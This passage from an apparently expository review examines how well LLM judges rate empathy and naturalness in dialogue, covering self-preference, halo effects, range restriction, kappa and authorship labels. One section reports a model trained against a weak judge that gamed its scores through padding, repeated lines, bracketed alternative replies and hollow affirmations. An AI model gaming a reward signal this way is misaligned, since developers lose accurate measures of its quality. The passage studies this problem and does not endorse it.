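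A general preference for length therefore can't explain why judges favoured the longest turns in Samanta and colleagues' group chats. A dislike of padding wouldn't have stopped them either, because a typical GPT-5.1 turn in those chats was roughly one full, well-made sentence, which contains no padding but is more than people usually say in a group chat. Samanta and colleagues describe one example in which the human raters preferred a concise exchange with interruptions and the judge chose the wordier chat.

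Judges' reactions to emotional language are another reason to doubt that they have one fixed taste. Lukassen and colleagues also rewrote answers to mathematics and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. They were mainly testing typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and are mostly adapted language models. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical typed decision model picked it 42% of the time instead of 99%. Tone also swayed the ordinary LLM judges of 2026, although they were less biased overall. So judges can count emotion against a text when the task is factual. In counselling, they may reward whatever resembles good counselling writing in general, which would also explain why they pay less attention to what the particular client needs.

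### A preference for its own writing

A judge might also favour text that it could have written itself. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures this with yes-or-no criteria. It counts how often a judge wrongly marks failed criteria as met, then divides the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

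On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with detailed criteria, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and it overestimated its own total by about 4 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.90) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.93) showed no sign of favouritism. Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.71, was harder on itself than on others. The correct answers came from a majority vote of five judges, including Sonnet and Maverick, so the ratios probably understate the bias somewhat.

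Favouritism was stronger on criteria about communication, which are closer to naturalness and empathy, than on criteria about accuracy. It was also much worse when a judge compared two texts side by side, perhaps because that makes it easier to recognize its own. Clear criteria don't remove the problem. On coding tasks, where automatic tests settle whether an answer works, GPT-5 was still 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models.

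Some judges show self-preference, but that can't explain why judges from other companies also ranked GPT-5.1's group chats first. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries.

Judges may more broadly favour text that reads like the work of a well-trained assistant, whichever company made it. This would better explain why judges from different companies agreed with each other much more than with people. It remains a conjecture that could be tested by measuring the probability each judge assigns to a text, then checking whether judges score the more predictable texts higher than people do.

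### One impression for every quality

Human raters often let their general impression of a person or text affect how they rate each quality. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the evidence for it in human ratings back to 1920. An LLM judge that gives six scores at once might do the same.

High correlations between a judge's scores for different skills don't prove that one score influences another, because good writers tend to be good at several things. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) therefore estimated how much of the correlation remained after accounting for essay quality and the judge's severity. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian students' practice essays on five skills. The remaining correlation between skills averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

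Sunkavalli then compared judges with trained human raters on two sets of English essays. On the first set, the typical judge's leftover correlation was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. Judges therefore seem no more prone to the effect than people, but its size depends heavily on the method, and Sunkavalli considers the question open.

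The effect depends partly on how researchers ask for scores. When six of the cheaper judges scored each skill in a separate request, the typical leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

The dialogue studies give mixed evidence on whether a judge scores every quality from one overall impression. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated o3-pro's dialogues on seven qualities, and its averages all fell between 4.97 and 5.00, while people's ranged from 3.87 for the sense of security the supporter gave to 4.57 for fluency. The judge's nearly identical scores look like one very favorable impression applied seven times. But its averages for the improved LLM-jp, a much weaker model, ranged from 2.40 to 3.90, a wider range than people's 2.99 to 3.94. So it can distinguish between the qualities when a text has visible flaws.

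The counselling results also count against this explanation. If the judges had based every score on one impression, they should have agreed with people about equally well on all six qualities. Instead, they agreed much more on Progress than on Coherence. The human raters also gave nearly uniform scores within each of the two sample sessions, so people and the judge may each have formed a single but different impression of the bad session. The halo effect can spread an error across the scales, but something else has to cause the error.

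### Reluctance to give low scores

Judges might rarely give polite text a low mark because the lowest points on an empathy scale usually describe coldness or misunderstanding, and a courteous reply seldom looks like either. Preference training may also make models comment generously on other people's work.

Language-model judges are not generally more lenient than human raters. When 12 of them scored Brazilian essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, 11 were harsher than the human reference, and the 12 averages ranged from 30 points above it to 189 below. On the English essays, every judge was harsher than the trained raters.

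A milder version is that judges avoid both ends of the scale. On the Brazilian essays, judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of that is a statistical illusion, because some essays land in the bottom fifth only because a human rater was unusually strict that day, and a second rater will tend to score them higher. Sunkavalli checked this on English essays with two independent human raters, sorting by one rater's scores and comparing with the other's. Judges still kept their scores too close to the middle on two of four sets, but not on the third, and on the fourth they did the reverse.

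The remaining explanation is that judges reward polite, competent dialogue. It fits the inflated empathy scores that Badawi and colleagues found, and Gemini's explanation of its perfect scores for o3-pro, which cited politeness. Gemini gave the two small Japanese models average scores well below people's, but the researchers who ran that comparison automatically gave the lowest score to dialogues in the wrong format, which may account for some of that gap. These results don't show whether politeness itself raises the score or just tends to come with other qualities that judges reward. To find out, researchers would need to have both people and model judges score polite and blunt versions of the same unhelpful reply.

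### What a transcript leaves out

A written conversation has no tone of voice, no pauses and no record of what two people have been through together. Without these, "Fine, do what you want" could be permission or the end of a friendship. This missing evidence doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't judge empathy.

But the human raters in these studies read the same transcripts. If the cues missing from a transcript made empathy impossible to judge, people would fail too, and they wouldn't agree with each other more than they agree with the judge. The transcripts in Meng and colleagues' study left nothing out, because models wrote the sessions as text and nobody spoke them.

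In Bavaresco and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o agreed with people much better on telephone conversations than on typed chat, the opposite of what we would expect if cues lost in transcription were the main problem. The comparison is imperfect because older chatbots wrote most of the typed replies, but it doesn't support that explanation. Access to sound isn't enough either, since the best model that listened to recorded conversations still identified human speakers less accurately than people did.

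The cues missing from a transcript could matter indirectly. A person reading it may imagine hearing the lines, or being the client, and fill in the gaps from years of conversation, while a language-model judge may fill them in differently or not at all. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns what readers bring to the text. The limits of transcripts matter more directly when researchers compare a judge with the people in the conversation, who know what they meant and how the replies made them feel.

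### Training a model against a judge

If a judge rewards the signs of a good reply, a model trained for high scores should learn to produce those signs. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) ran this experiment in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They wanted a model that could predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation, but the outcome was worse than they had hoped.

As a first check of how well judges agree with people, Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge tested, rated 50 samples on four qualities. Its correlation with human ratings was above 0.5 for whether a reply had the same meaning as the real person's and for whether it contained all the same information, but 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style. This order fits the phrase-matching explanation, since meaning and information are easier to check against the words. With 50 samples, however, the true correlation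 for intention could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.56, so the difference between the two pairs is uncertain.

The researchers dropped intention and style and trained on the other two qualities. Opus would have been too expensive to use as the judge during training, so they used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model whose scores on those two qualities agreed fairly well with Opus's. The model being trained was another copy of Qwen2.5-3B. It wrote 16 replies for each conversation, and the training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

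The model's scores climbed steadily to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when it could reason before replying, but its replies became less like a person's. The researchers measured this by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the real person had said, where values closer to zero are better. They also had two people choose between the model's line and the real one.

| Training | Log-probability of the real reply | How often people preferred the model's line |
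|---|---|---|
| None | -3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's scores | -4.4 | Never |
| Judge's scores, with reasoning | -10.2 | Never |
| Real conversations | -1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real conversations, with reasoning | -1.24 | 49.75% |

The reasoning model trained on real conversations came close to an even split in comparisons with real people. The models trained for the judge's approval lost every comparison, including the ones the untrained model could have won. Reasoning made the models better at whatever their training rewarded, so it helped the model trained on real conversations and hurt those trained for the judge's approval.

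The judge-trained models wrote very long replies, reaffirmed details that the other speaker had just given, and asked unnecessary clarifying questions. Some repeated recent lines word for word, or put several possible replies in parentheses so that one might match. One reply was an implausibly long monologue full of tangential worries, and another piled up affirmations and politeness without really responding to the conversation. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, new ones appeared.

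This resembles the therapist who kept praising the same plan, but the cause may be partly different. The judge was checking whether a reply covered everything in the real one, not rating its warmth, and a longer reply that restates more of the conversation is more likely to do that. Some of the padding was therefore a sensible response to the scoring criteria. The affirmations and excess politeness are harder to explain this way and suggest that the judge gave credit for sounding attentive.

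The experiment also shows that a judge's agreement with people on ordinary text can be misleading. Gandhi and colleagues chose the two qualities on which judges agreed best with people and had the judge score each in a separate request, but training still produced replies that scored well and that people never preferred. A developer who uses a judge to choose between finished chatbots optimizes for its scores much less than this training did, but one who repeatedly revises a chatbot to raise its empathy score is doing something similar by hand.

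All of the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge resists exploits found against a weak one. No model was trained against Opus itself, so it is unknown whether training would have exposed other weaknesses.

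## How much of the gap comes from the statistics?

The explanations for why judges reward warmth and fluency rest on the assumption that judges really misrate empathy and naturalness. Much of the evidence for that is a handful of correlations close to zero, such as the 0.01 between GPT-5-Nano's Empathy scores and people's in Meng and colleagues' counselling sessions. A correlation that low can also come from scores that barely vary, human raters who disagree, or a small sample, so it doesn't prove that a judge can't recognize empathy. These problems explain more of the result for empathy than for naturalness.

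### Scores crowded near the top

When nearly all items get similar scores, a correlation falls even if the rater is just as accurate. Psychologists call this range restriction and know it best from admissions tests. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated a school admitting the top 20% of 1,000 applicants, ranked on a combination of test score and school grades. The test's correlation with later success was 0.57 among all applicants but only 0.40 among those admitted, even after a correction for the effect of combining the test with grades. The test was equally informative in both groups, but the admitted students had more similar test scores, so other factors accounted for more of the variation in their success.

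Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard formula for estimating the full correlation from a narrow sample. Rearranged, it predicts what the narrow sample will show:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation across the full range, r′ is the correlation in the narrow sample, and u is the standard deviation of the narrow sample divided by that of the full range. Suppose a judge's correlation with people has a true value of r = 0.6. That is realistic, since *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median of 0.69 across 13 studies that compared judges with experts. If u is 0.3, the formula gives r′ = 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22. If u is 0.1, it gives 0.07. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and equally large errors at every level. The second assumption is doubtful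 on a scale that stops at 5, so these figures are rough.

The counselling scores were bunched closely together. For sessions written by GPT-5-Nano, the judges' average Empathy scores were 4.90 and 4.98 out of 5. The human raters' scores were similarly bunched for the sessions by LLaMA and Phi-4, which made up 40 of the 120 sessions, so a judge had almost no variation in human scores to match there.

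Still, crowding can't explain the whole gap. The table shows GLM-5's average scores for GPT-5-Nano's sessions and its correlations with human scores across all 120 sessions.

| Quality | GLM-5's average | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.98 | 0.03 |
| Progress | 4.94 | 0.54 |
| Adherence | 4.94 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 4.93 | 0.13 |
| Naturalness | 4.81 | 0.17 |
| Depth | 3.55 | 0.31 |

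Progress averages as close to 5 as Adherence and Coherence do, but it has the highest correlation in the study. One reason is that the correlations also cover the other five models. Both judges gave Gemma's and OpenChat's sessions overall scores between 2.6 and 3.2, so the judges' Empathy scores probably varied more across the whole sample than 4.90 and 4.98 suggest.

A narrow spread of scores can also be the judge's error. People gave the therapist who kept praising the same plan a 2 for Empathy, but GPT-5-Nano gave that session a 5. Correcting for range restriction in such a case would hide the judge's failure to tell good sessions from bad ones. The low correlation would be an artefact if all the sessions were equally empathic, because a judge would then be right to give them all a 5.

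When scores are this close together, the remaining correlation can depend on very few dialogues. She and colleagues' judge gave o3-pro an average of 4.99 for picking up the patient's exact emotion, which in whole-number scores means 99 fives and one four. The correlation of 0.16 on that measure therefore reflects how people happened to rate the one dialogue that got a four.

### High agreement with a low kappa

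Scores that bunch together also distort kappa. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that give emotional support over many months and have to remember what a user said earlier. GPT-4o scored the dialogues from 1 to 5 on memory, personalization and emotional support, and the researchers compared its scores on a sample of 30 with human ratings. They did this for two versions of one chatbot, one that read the user's whole history and one that searched for the most relevant past sessions.

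| Version | Exact agreement | Average gap | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole history | 70% | 0.40 points | 0.57 |
| Searches past sessions | 86.7% | 0.17 points | 0.19 |

GPT-4o agreed with people more often on the searching version, and its scores were closer to theirs, but its kappa was only a third as high. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, because people gave that version's dialogues mostly top scores. Two raters who both nearly always answer 5 will nearly always agree by chance, and kappa is calculated to discount chance agreement.

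*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows how the balance of labels affects kappa, using two examiners who agree on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa is 0.18 if 52 of those agreements are "yes" and one is "no", but 0.77 if 27 are "yes" and 26 are "no".

Chen and colleagues conclude from the high exact agreement that GPT-4o still matches people reasonably well, but this agreement is weak evidence. Suppose people give 26 of 30 dialogues a 5 and the other four a 4. A judge that gives every dialogue a 5 will agree with them 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0. A better test is whether the judge scores the four weaker dialogues lower, but four are too few to measure that reliably.

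### Human raters who disagree

Even a perfect judge wouldn't correlate perfectly with human scores, because raters are inconsistent. The highest correlation it could reach is the square root of the human scores' reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the items. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) applies this limit to scores for second-language speech. One rater's reliability was only 0.37, but the panel's consensus had a reliability of 0.98, so a perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.99 with the consensus. The same reasoning predicted a correlation of 0.60 between a single rater and the consensus, and the measured correlation was 0.62.

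Meng and colleagues' two raters had a weighted kappa of 0.51. If we treat that as the reliability of one rater, the limit is √0.51, or 0.71. Averaging the two raters' scores raises the reliability to 2 × 0.51 / (1 + 0.51), or 0.68, and the limit to 0.82. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Reliability of one rater | Highest correlation with one rater | Highest correlation with the average of two |
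|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

Using kappa this way is an approximation because weighted kappa, unlike a correlation, falls when one rater is consistently stricter than the other. The 0.51 also combines all six qualities. Kappa for Empathy alone could be much lower, since scores clustered close together lower kappa.

Even so, human disagreement can't produce a correlation of 0.01 by itself. A judge with a true correlation of 0.6 would still reach about 0.43 against one rater with a reliability of 0.51, and the human scores would have to be almost random to bring that down to 0.01. Rater noise also explains almost none of the judges' failure on adherence. The human raters' kappa for adherence was 0.79, so the limit is about 0.89, and dividing the judges' correlations of 0.11 and 0.17 by that limit gives 0.12 and 0.19.

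Noisy human ratings can also make a judge look better than it is. *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that if two people give an item different labels, a third label chosen at random can't agree with them less than they agree with each other. On items that divide people, even a random judge can seem as good as a human rater. The difference between judges and people becomes clear only on items where people agree. Zhang and Traum found that judges agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another, but this result calls for caution because their two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.44.

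### What 120 dialogues can show

A sample correlation also varies by chance. For correlations near zero, the 95% margin is roughly 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of dialogues. For 120 dialogues the margin is 0.18, so the observed 0.01 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.17 to 0.19. With 50 dialogues the margin is 0.29. A margin of 0.05 would require about 1,500 human-rated dialogues.

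Very small samples can produce misleading correlations. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), GPT-4o marked models' answers to open-ended questions from Japan's national school assessment. On the Japanese-language questions, the correlation between the models' accuracy as marked by GPT-4o and as marked by humans was about zero. Without the open-weight models, it was -0.60. There were only four such questions, and human markers put the models' accuracy near 25%, so the paper attributes the result partly to the small sample and the narrow range of accuracy.

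The margin matters most when researchers compare qualities. For GLM-5, the Pearson correlation was statistically significant on Depth (0.31) but not on Naturalness (0.17). This doesn't establish that GLM-5 rates Depth better. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* calls drawing that kind of conclusion from such results malpractice, because it compares the results of two separate tests without testing the difference between the correlations.

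To test the difference, we convert each correlation with the formula ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which makes the sampling error nearly the same for all values of r. Depth becomes 0.324 and Naturalness 0.168, a difference of 0.156. The standard error of that difference is √(2/117), or 0.131, so the gap is 1.2 standard errors. If the true correlations were equal, a gap at least this large would occur 23% of the time. The table gives this probability for four pairs of qualities.

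| Qualities compared | GPT-5-Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and Naturalness | 0.4% | 23% |
| Depth and Empathy | 0.4% | 3% |
| Progress and Naturalness | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Progress and Empathy | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

These figures assume that the two correlations came from different sessions, but they came from the same ones. The statistical package *cocor* has tests for correlations from the same sessions, but they require knowing how the scores for the two qualities correlate. If that correlation were 0.5 for both the judge and the people, the 23% would fall to about 17%, which is still too high to be convincing.

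Both judges were therefore better at rating Progress than Naturalness or Empathy. GPT-5-Nano was also clearly better at rating Depth than Naturalness, but for GLM-5, the stronger model, that difference could be due to chance, so the evidence that judges handle Depth well and Naturalness badly comes mostly from the smaller judge.

### One dialogue or the average of many

A judge's agreement with people also depends on whether researchers compare scores for single dialogues (dialogue-level agreement) or each chatbot's average (system-level agreement). *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports that judges' and people's scores for guardedness had a correlation of 0.60 across 300 single samples of behaviour and 0.78 across the averages of the 25 models. The researchers chose the 300 samples to cover a wide range of scores, which raises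 correlations just as range restriction lowers them.

Suppose three chatbots each write four replies, and a person and a language-model judge score every reply from 1 to 5.

| Chatbot | Person's scores | Judge's scores | Person's average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| B | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| C | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

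The correlation is 1.00 between the chatbots' averages, 0 within each chatbot's replies, and 0.21 across all 12 replies. A developer could therefore rely on this judge to choose a chatbot, but not to find chatbot A's cold replies.

The typical random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of replies. Even with its leniency corrected, Badawi and colleagues' Claude judge would be off by almost 0.9 points on a typical reply. If those errors were independent, the error in an average of 1,000 replies would be about 0.03 points. The experts' averages for the nine chatbots ranged from 3.62 to 4.60, so errors of that size would hardly change the ranking.

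Errors that go in the same direction for every reply from one chatbot don't average out. Gemini's preference for o3-pro over the DeepSeek model, which people didn't share, may be such an error. If so, more dialogues would only have measured it more precisely.

### Findings that don't depend on a correlation

None of these problems alone could plausibly turn a true correlation of 0.6 into 0.01, but together they might. For Empathy, a spread of 0.3 would lower the correlation to 0.22, and noise in the human ratings would lower it further, to between 0.16 and 0.18. A sample of 120 would then show a correlation of 0.01 or less roughly one time in 20. This scenario requires very crowded scores and some bad luck, and it probably counts part of the reduction twice, since crowded scores also lower the raters' kappa. Still, the near-zero figure for Empathy is compatible with a judge that has some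 real ability.

The statistical explanation is much weaker for Naturalness. People rated GPT-5-Nano's sessions 3.20 on average and GPT-5-Nano rated them 4.39, so both sets of ratings had room to vary. Without compressed ratings, a judge with a true correlation of 0.6 should have reached at least 0.4. The observed correlation of 0.01 is more than four standard errors below that, too far to be due to chance.

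Some of the evidence against judges doesn't involve correlations. Badawi and colleagues' judges inflated Empathy across thousands of replies, and the sampling error in averages of that many scores is tiny. Correlations can also miss large differences in level. Sunkavalli's 12 essay judges all had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest judge's average was 219 points below the most generous one's on a 1,000-point scale. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

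Some clear misses on flawed dialogues also remain after accounting for the statistics. The judge gave the repetitive counselling session a 5 for Naturalness where people gave it a 1, a gap far larger than ordinary disagreement between raters. That is only one session, but Mendonça and colleagues' judges also detected a lack of empathy less well than people did, in a comparison where label noise lowered the measured accuracy of both.

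Controlled tests measure how a judge responds to a known change, so noise in human ratings doesn't affect what they show about the judge. For example, Samanta and colleagues replaced one speaker in a group chat. The judges unanimously preferred the chats with GPT-5.1's lines, and that result would stand even if the human votes were pure noise.

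## Whose judgement of empathy should a judge be measured against?

A judge's agreement with humans depends on whose scores it is compared with, and researchers have chosen very different raters. Meng and colleagues used two raters with clinical training, She and colleagues used crowdworkers, and Kumar and colleagues used both crowdworkers and experts. Few researchers asked the person who received the support, so a judge that matches the human scores may still be poor at predicting whether that person felt understood.

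Suppose a man writes that his mother has cancer, and a friend replies, "I'm so sorry. What did the doctors say?" A trained expert will notice that the friend asked for facts and didn't address his fear. An ordinary reader may find the message kind. Of the three, only the man knows if he has answered the same question nine times that day, or if this friend hasn't called in two years. But he may score the reply too high out of gratitude, and he has no particular reason to notice its technique.

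### Support-seekers against experts

Kumar and colleagues could compare support-seekers, crowdworkers and experts on one of their four datasets, Perceived Empathy. The support-seekers recorded an account of a difficult situation, and strangers wrote back. The support-seekers then rated how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. Crowdworkers and experts estimated the same six ratings from the text. The median weighted kappa with the support-seekers was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts.

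Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers did better only because they, like the support-seekers, tend to give high scores. Support-seekers mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because criticizing a stranger's kindness feels rude.

Shared generosity can't produce a kappa of 0.33 by itself, because kappa discounts chance agreement. The crowdworkers must have recognized, to some extent, which replies the support-seekers liked more. A difference in generosity could still have lowered the experts' figure. If two raters' scores are equally spread, weighted kappa is roughly

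kappa = 2r / (2 + g²)

where r is the correlation between their scores and g is the gap between their averages, in standard deviations. If the experts had ranked the replies as well as the crowdworkers did, with r at 0.33, they would have had to score two standard deviations lower than the support-seekers for kappa to fall to 0.11. That is a big gap, though a possible one when support-seekers used mainly the top of the scale. Reporting the correlations as well would have settled how much of the difference is generosity.

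A rival explanation is that experts measure technique, which isn't what makes people feel supported. Much of the same team later suggested, in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, that people may feel heard just from noticing that someone intends to comfort them. If so, the support-seekers' high scores were honest reports of how they felt, and the experts were too strict to predict them.

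The data can't show which of these explanations is right. There were only 50 replies, and the six questions overlap so much that they amount to little more than one comparison. The replies also came from an experiment on whether people feel less heard when they think an AI wrote to them, so some support-seekers may have been reacting to the supposed author as well as to the words.

Kumar and colleagues don't report how well Gemini agreed with the support-seekers. On these six questions, Gemini's kappa was 0.45 to 0.63 with the experts and 0.06 to 0.13 with the crowdworkers, so it was probably about as bad as the experts at predicting how the support-seekers felt.

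Gemini resembled the experts partly by design. The three experts co-wrote the paper, and Gemini's prompt contained the team's guide to empathic communication, along with conversations that experts had scored. Under the guide, supporters should acknowledge feelings first and ask permission before giving advice. Many counsellors would agree, but a judge that follows the guide is applying one view of good support.

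### Ordinary readers

Ordinary readers are cheaper to recruit than experts, and there is better evidence that LLM scores predict ordinary readers' preferences. In *Practicing with Language Models*, 968 Americans each had three four-minute chats comforting GPT-4o, which played a person with a problem such as a lost job or a parent's death. GPT-4o also scored each participant on six behaviours, adding points for three good ones, such as encouraging the other person to say more, and subtracting points for three bad ones, such as giving unsolicited advice.

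The researchers then showed each of 150 new people ten pairs of these conversations and asked, "Which conversation would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard?" The readers had no training and saw no scores.

| Gap between the LLM's scores | Readers who chose the higher-scored conversation | Prediction of a curve fitted to all 1,500 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% | 51% |
| 5 points | 73% | 65% |
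| 10 points | 93% | 79% |

The LLM's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with a ranking of all the conversations based on readers' choices, and 0.85 with a ranking based on the LLM's own side-by-side choices.

These results are good partly because of the choice of material. People wrote all the supportive messages, and the researchers picked three conversations from each tenth of the LLM's ranking for every scenario, so the sample ran evenly from terrible to excellent. At a gap of one point, the scores were no better than chance, and a developer comparing two good chatbots will mostly face small gaps.

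The study also had no human recipient, so readers had to guess on behalf of an imaginary person. This is common in research on empathy. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes a review of 15 studies comparing AI replies with clinicians', many of which used stand-ins for the patients and relied heavily on unvalidated questionnaires.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, studied what people respond to when they stand in for patients. They took 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with a physician's reply and a chatbot's reply, and asked 1,454 people to read one reply each while imagining they were the patient. Trained assistants separately coded the replies for 13 features, including reassurance, signs of listening and a hurried tone.

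Those features, combined into a few groups, explained 62% of the variation in empathy ratings for the physicians' replies but only 22% for the chatbot's. The chatbot's ratings varied about as much as the physicians', so range restriction alone doesn't explain the difference. This suggests that observable properties predict perceived empathy well in messages written by people but poorly in a chatbot's, which fits the pattern of LLM judges doing better on human-written text.

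People's ratings of their own support are a poor standard for a judge. In *Practicing with Language Models*, 87% of supporters said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but GPT-4o agreed for only 9%. Their self-ratings explained less than 3% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores on each of the three questions they answered.

### People who rate their own chats

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of a judge against the people receiving the replies. In the study, 109 employees of a large technology company took real problems, from writing tasks to family conflicts, to one of four chatbots. After each of 695 conversations, they rated every reply from "very poor" to "very good" on seven aspects of empathy.

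The researchers then gave GPT-4o 672 of the conversations and the same definitions. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with the users' scores, and 49% of the time it chose the same level on the five-level scale. Suh and colleagues call this encouraging, but users had rated 314 of the conversations "very good" overall, so a judge that always answered "very good" would have been right 47% of the time. Having so many ratings at the top of the scale also limits the correlation. The study had no outside human readers, so it is unclear whether people would have predicted the users' ratings any better.

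The users' comments help explain why the task is hard. One user saw a chatbot's disclaimer that its examples were simplified as a sign that it was really considering the request, though few outside readers would score a disclaimer as empathy. Another user wrote about the guilt of suing a sister. The chatbot began by saying it was really sorry, then recommended a mental-health professional. The user described this as "a 'cry out' for help met with 'I can't help you'", but a rubric might well have credited the reply for its opening expression of sympathy.

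One bad reply could also lower the score of a whole conversation. Conversations in which users had rated at least one reply poor scored 0.66 points lower overall on the five-point scale, after adjusting for the chatbot, the topic and the user's traits. A judge that averages a bad reply with many pleasant ones would understate this effect.

Users' own reports have limits too. For *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built three versions of a chatbot that coaches people to exercise. One avoided empathy, one responded as GPT-4o normally does, and one looked for openings for empathy, such as self-criticism, and responded as a health professional might. Thirteen people tried the versions over six weeks. They struggled to tell them apart, and often rated the unempathic one as more engaging and useful. Yet the more empathic versions were associated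 with larger average increases in daily steps and a faster-growing intention to follow advice.

Li and colleagues conclude that users' ratings of empathy may not be a reliable way to assess a chatbot. Thirteen people are too few to establish that empathy caused the extra walking. But the result suggests that what helps people can differ from what they notice, and a judge trained to predict users' ratings would miss help that users don't notice.

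### The same reply under two labels

Recipients judge a reply's empathy partly by who they think wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received a reply written by a language model. Some thought it came from a person, and others knew it came from an AI. Those who thought a person had written it rated it as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive feelings.

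The table gives the label's effect on empathy ratings in several experiments as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.34 means a random person in the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person in the "AI" group about 59% of the time.

| Experiment | Who rated the text | Advantage of the "human" label |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | People whose own experience it answered | 0.34 |
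| Zhao's replication | People whose own experience it answered | 0.47 |
| *Influence of believed AI involvement* | Readers of medical advice | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, first study | Readers of relationship advice | Not significant |
| Festor and colleagues, second study | Readers of relationship advice | 0.21, for emotional empathy only |

Zhao's (2025) class project, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first experiment with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled as coming from a human working with AI no higher than advice labelled as coming from AI alone. The labels didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand, so they didn't simply make people harsher about everything.

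Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found the weakest effects of labelling who wrote the advice. In their first study, 31% of participants couldn't correctly recall the instructions, which included the supposed author. The researchers excluded them, then repeated the label on every page in the second study, where it did have some effect. The actual author mattered more than the label, as readers rated GPT-4's advice higher for cognitive empathy than people's advice (d = 0.50 in the first study and 0.68 in the second).

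Labels seem to matter more to recipients than to onlookers, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. The average empathy ratings from Ruben and colleagues' stand-in patients, out of 5, show the same balance between label and text.

| Who wrote the reply | Readers thought it was a chatbot | Readers thought it was a physician |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

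The label was worth about 0.3 points and the text about 1 point.

*Attitudes towards AI counseling* provides the clearest evidence that the difference in ratings doesn't come from the words. All participants talked to the same chatbot. Those who believed it was human rated the quality of its support at 7.12 on average, while those who knew it was an AI rated it at 6.34. When the researchers told the first group it was an AI, their ratings of the same session fell.

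A judge that sees only the text can't reproduce the effect of an AI label on people's ratings, because it receives the same input however the reply is labelled. Its scores can differ only by random variation. Adding the label to the prompt would let the judge mark AI replies down, but the size of the penalty would be a guess at how much the label lowers people's ratings.

Whether a judge should include the penalty for AI authorship depends on what researchers want to know. If they want to know which writer expresses empathy better, the label is a source of bias, and they should hide it from people and judges alike. If they want to predict how users will feel about a chatbot, the judge should include the penalty, because users normally know they are talking to a machine. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty varies between replies, since the effect came mainly from those that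 emphasized shared feeling and care. The penalty could therefore change how chatbots rank instead of lowering all their scores equally. Someone who knows the author is a machine may accept "that sounds exhausting" and reject "my heart aches for you", whereas a judge that scores the text alone would probably prefer the second.

### When disagreement is information

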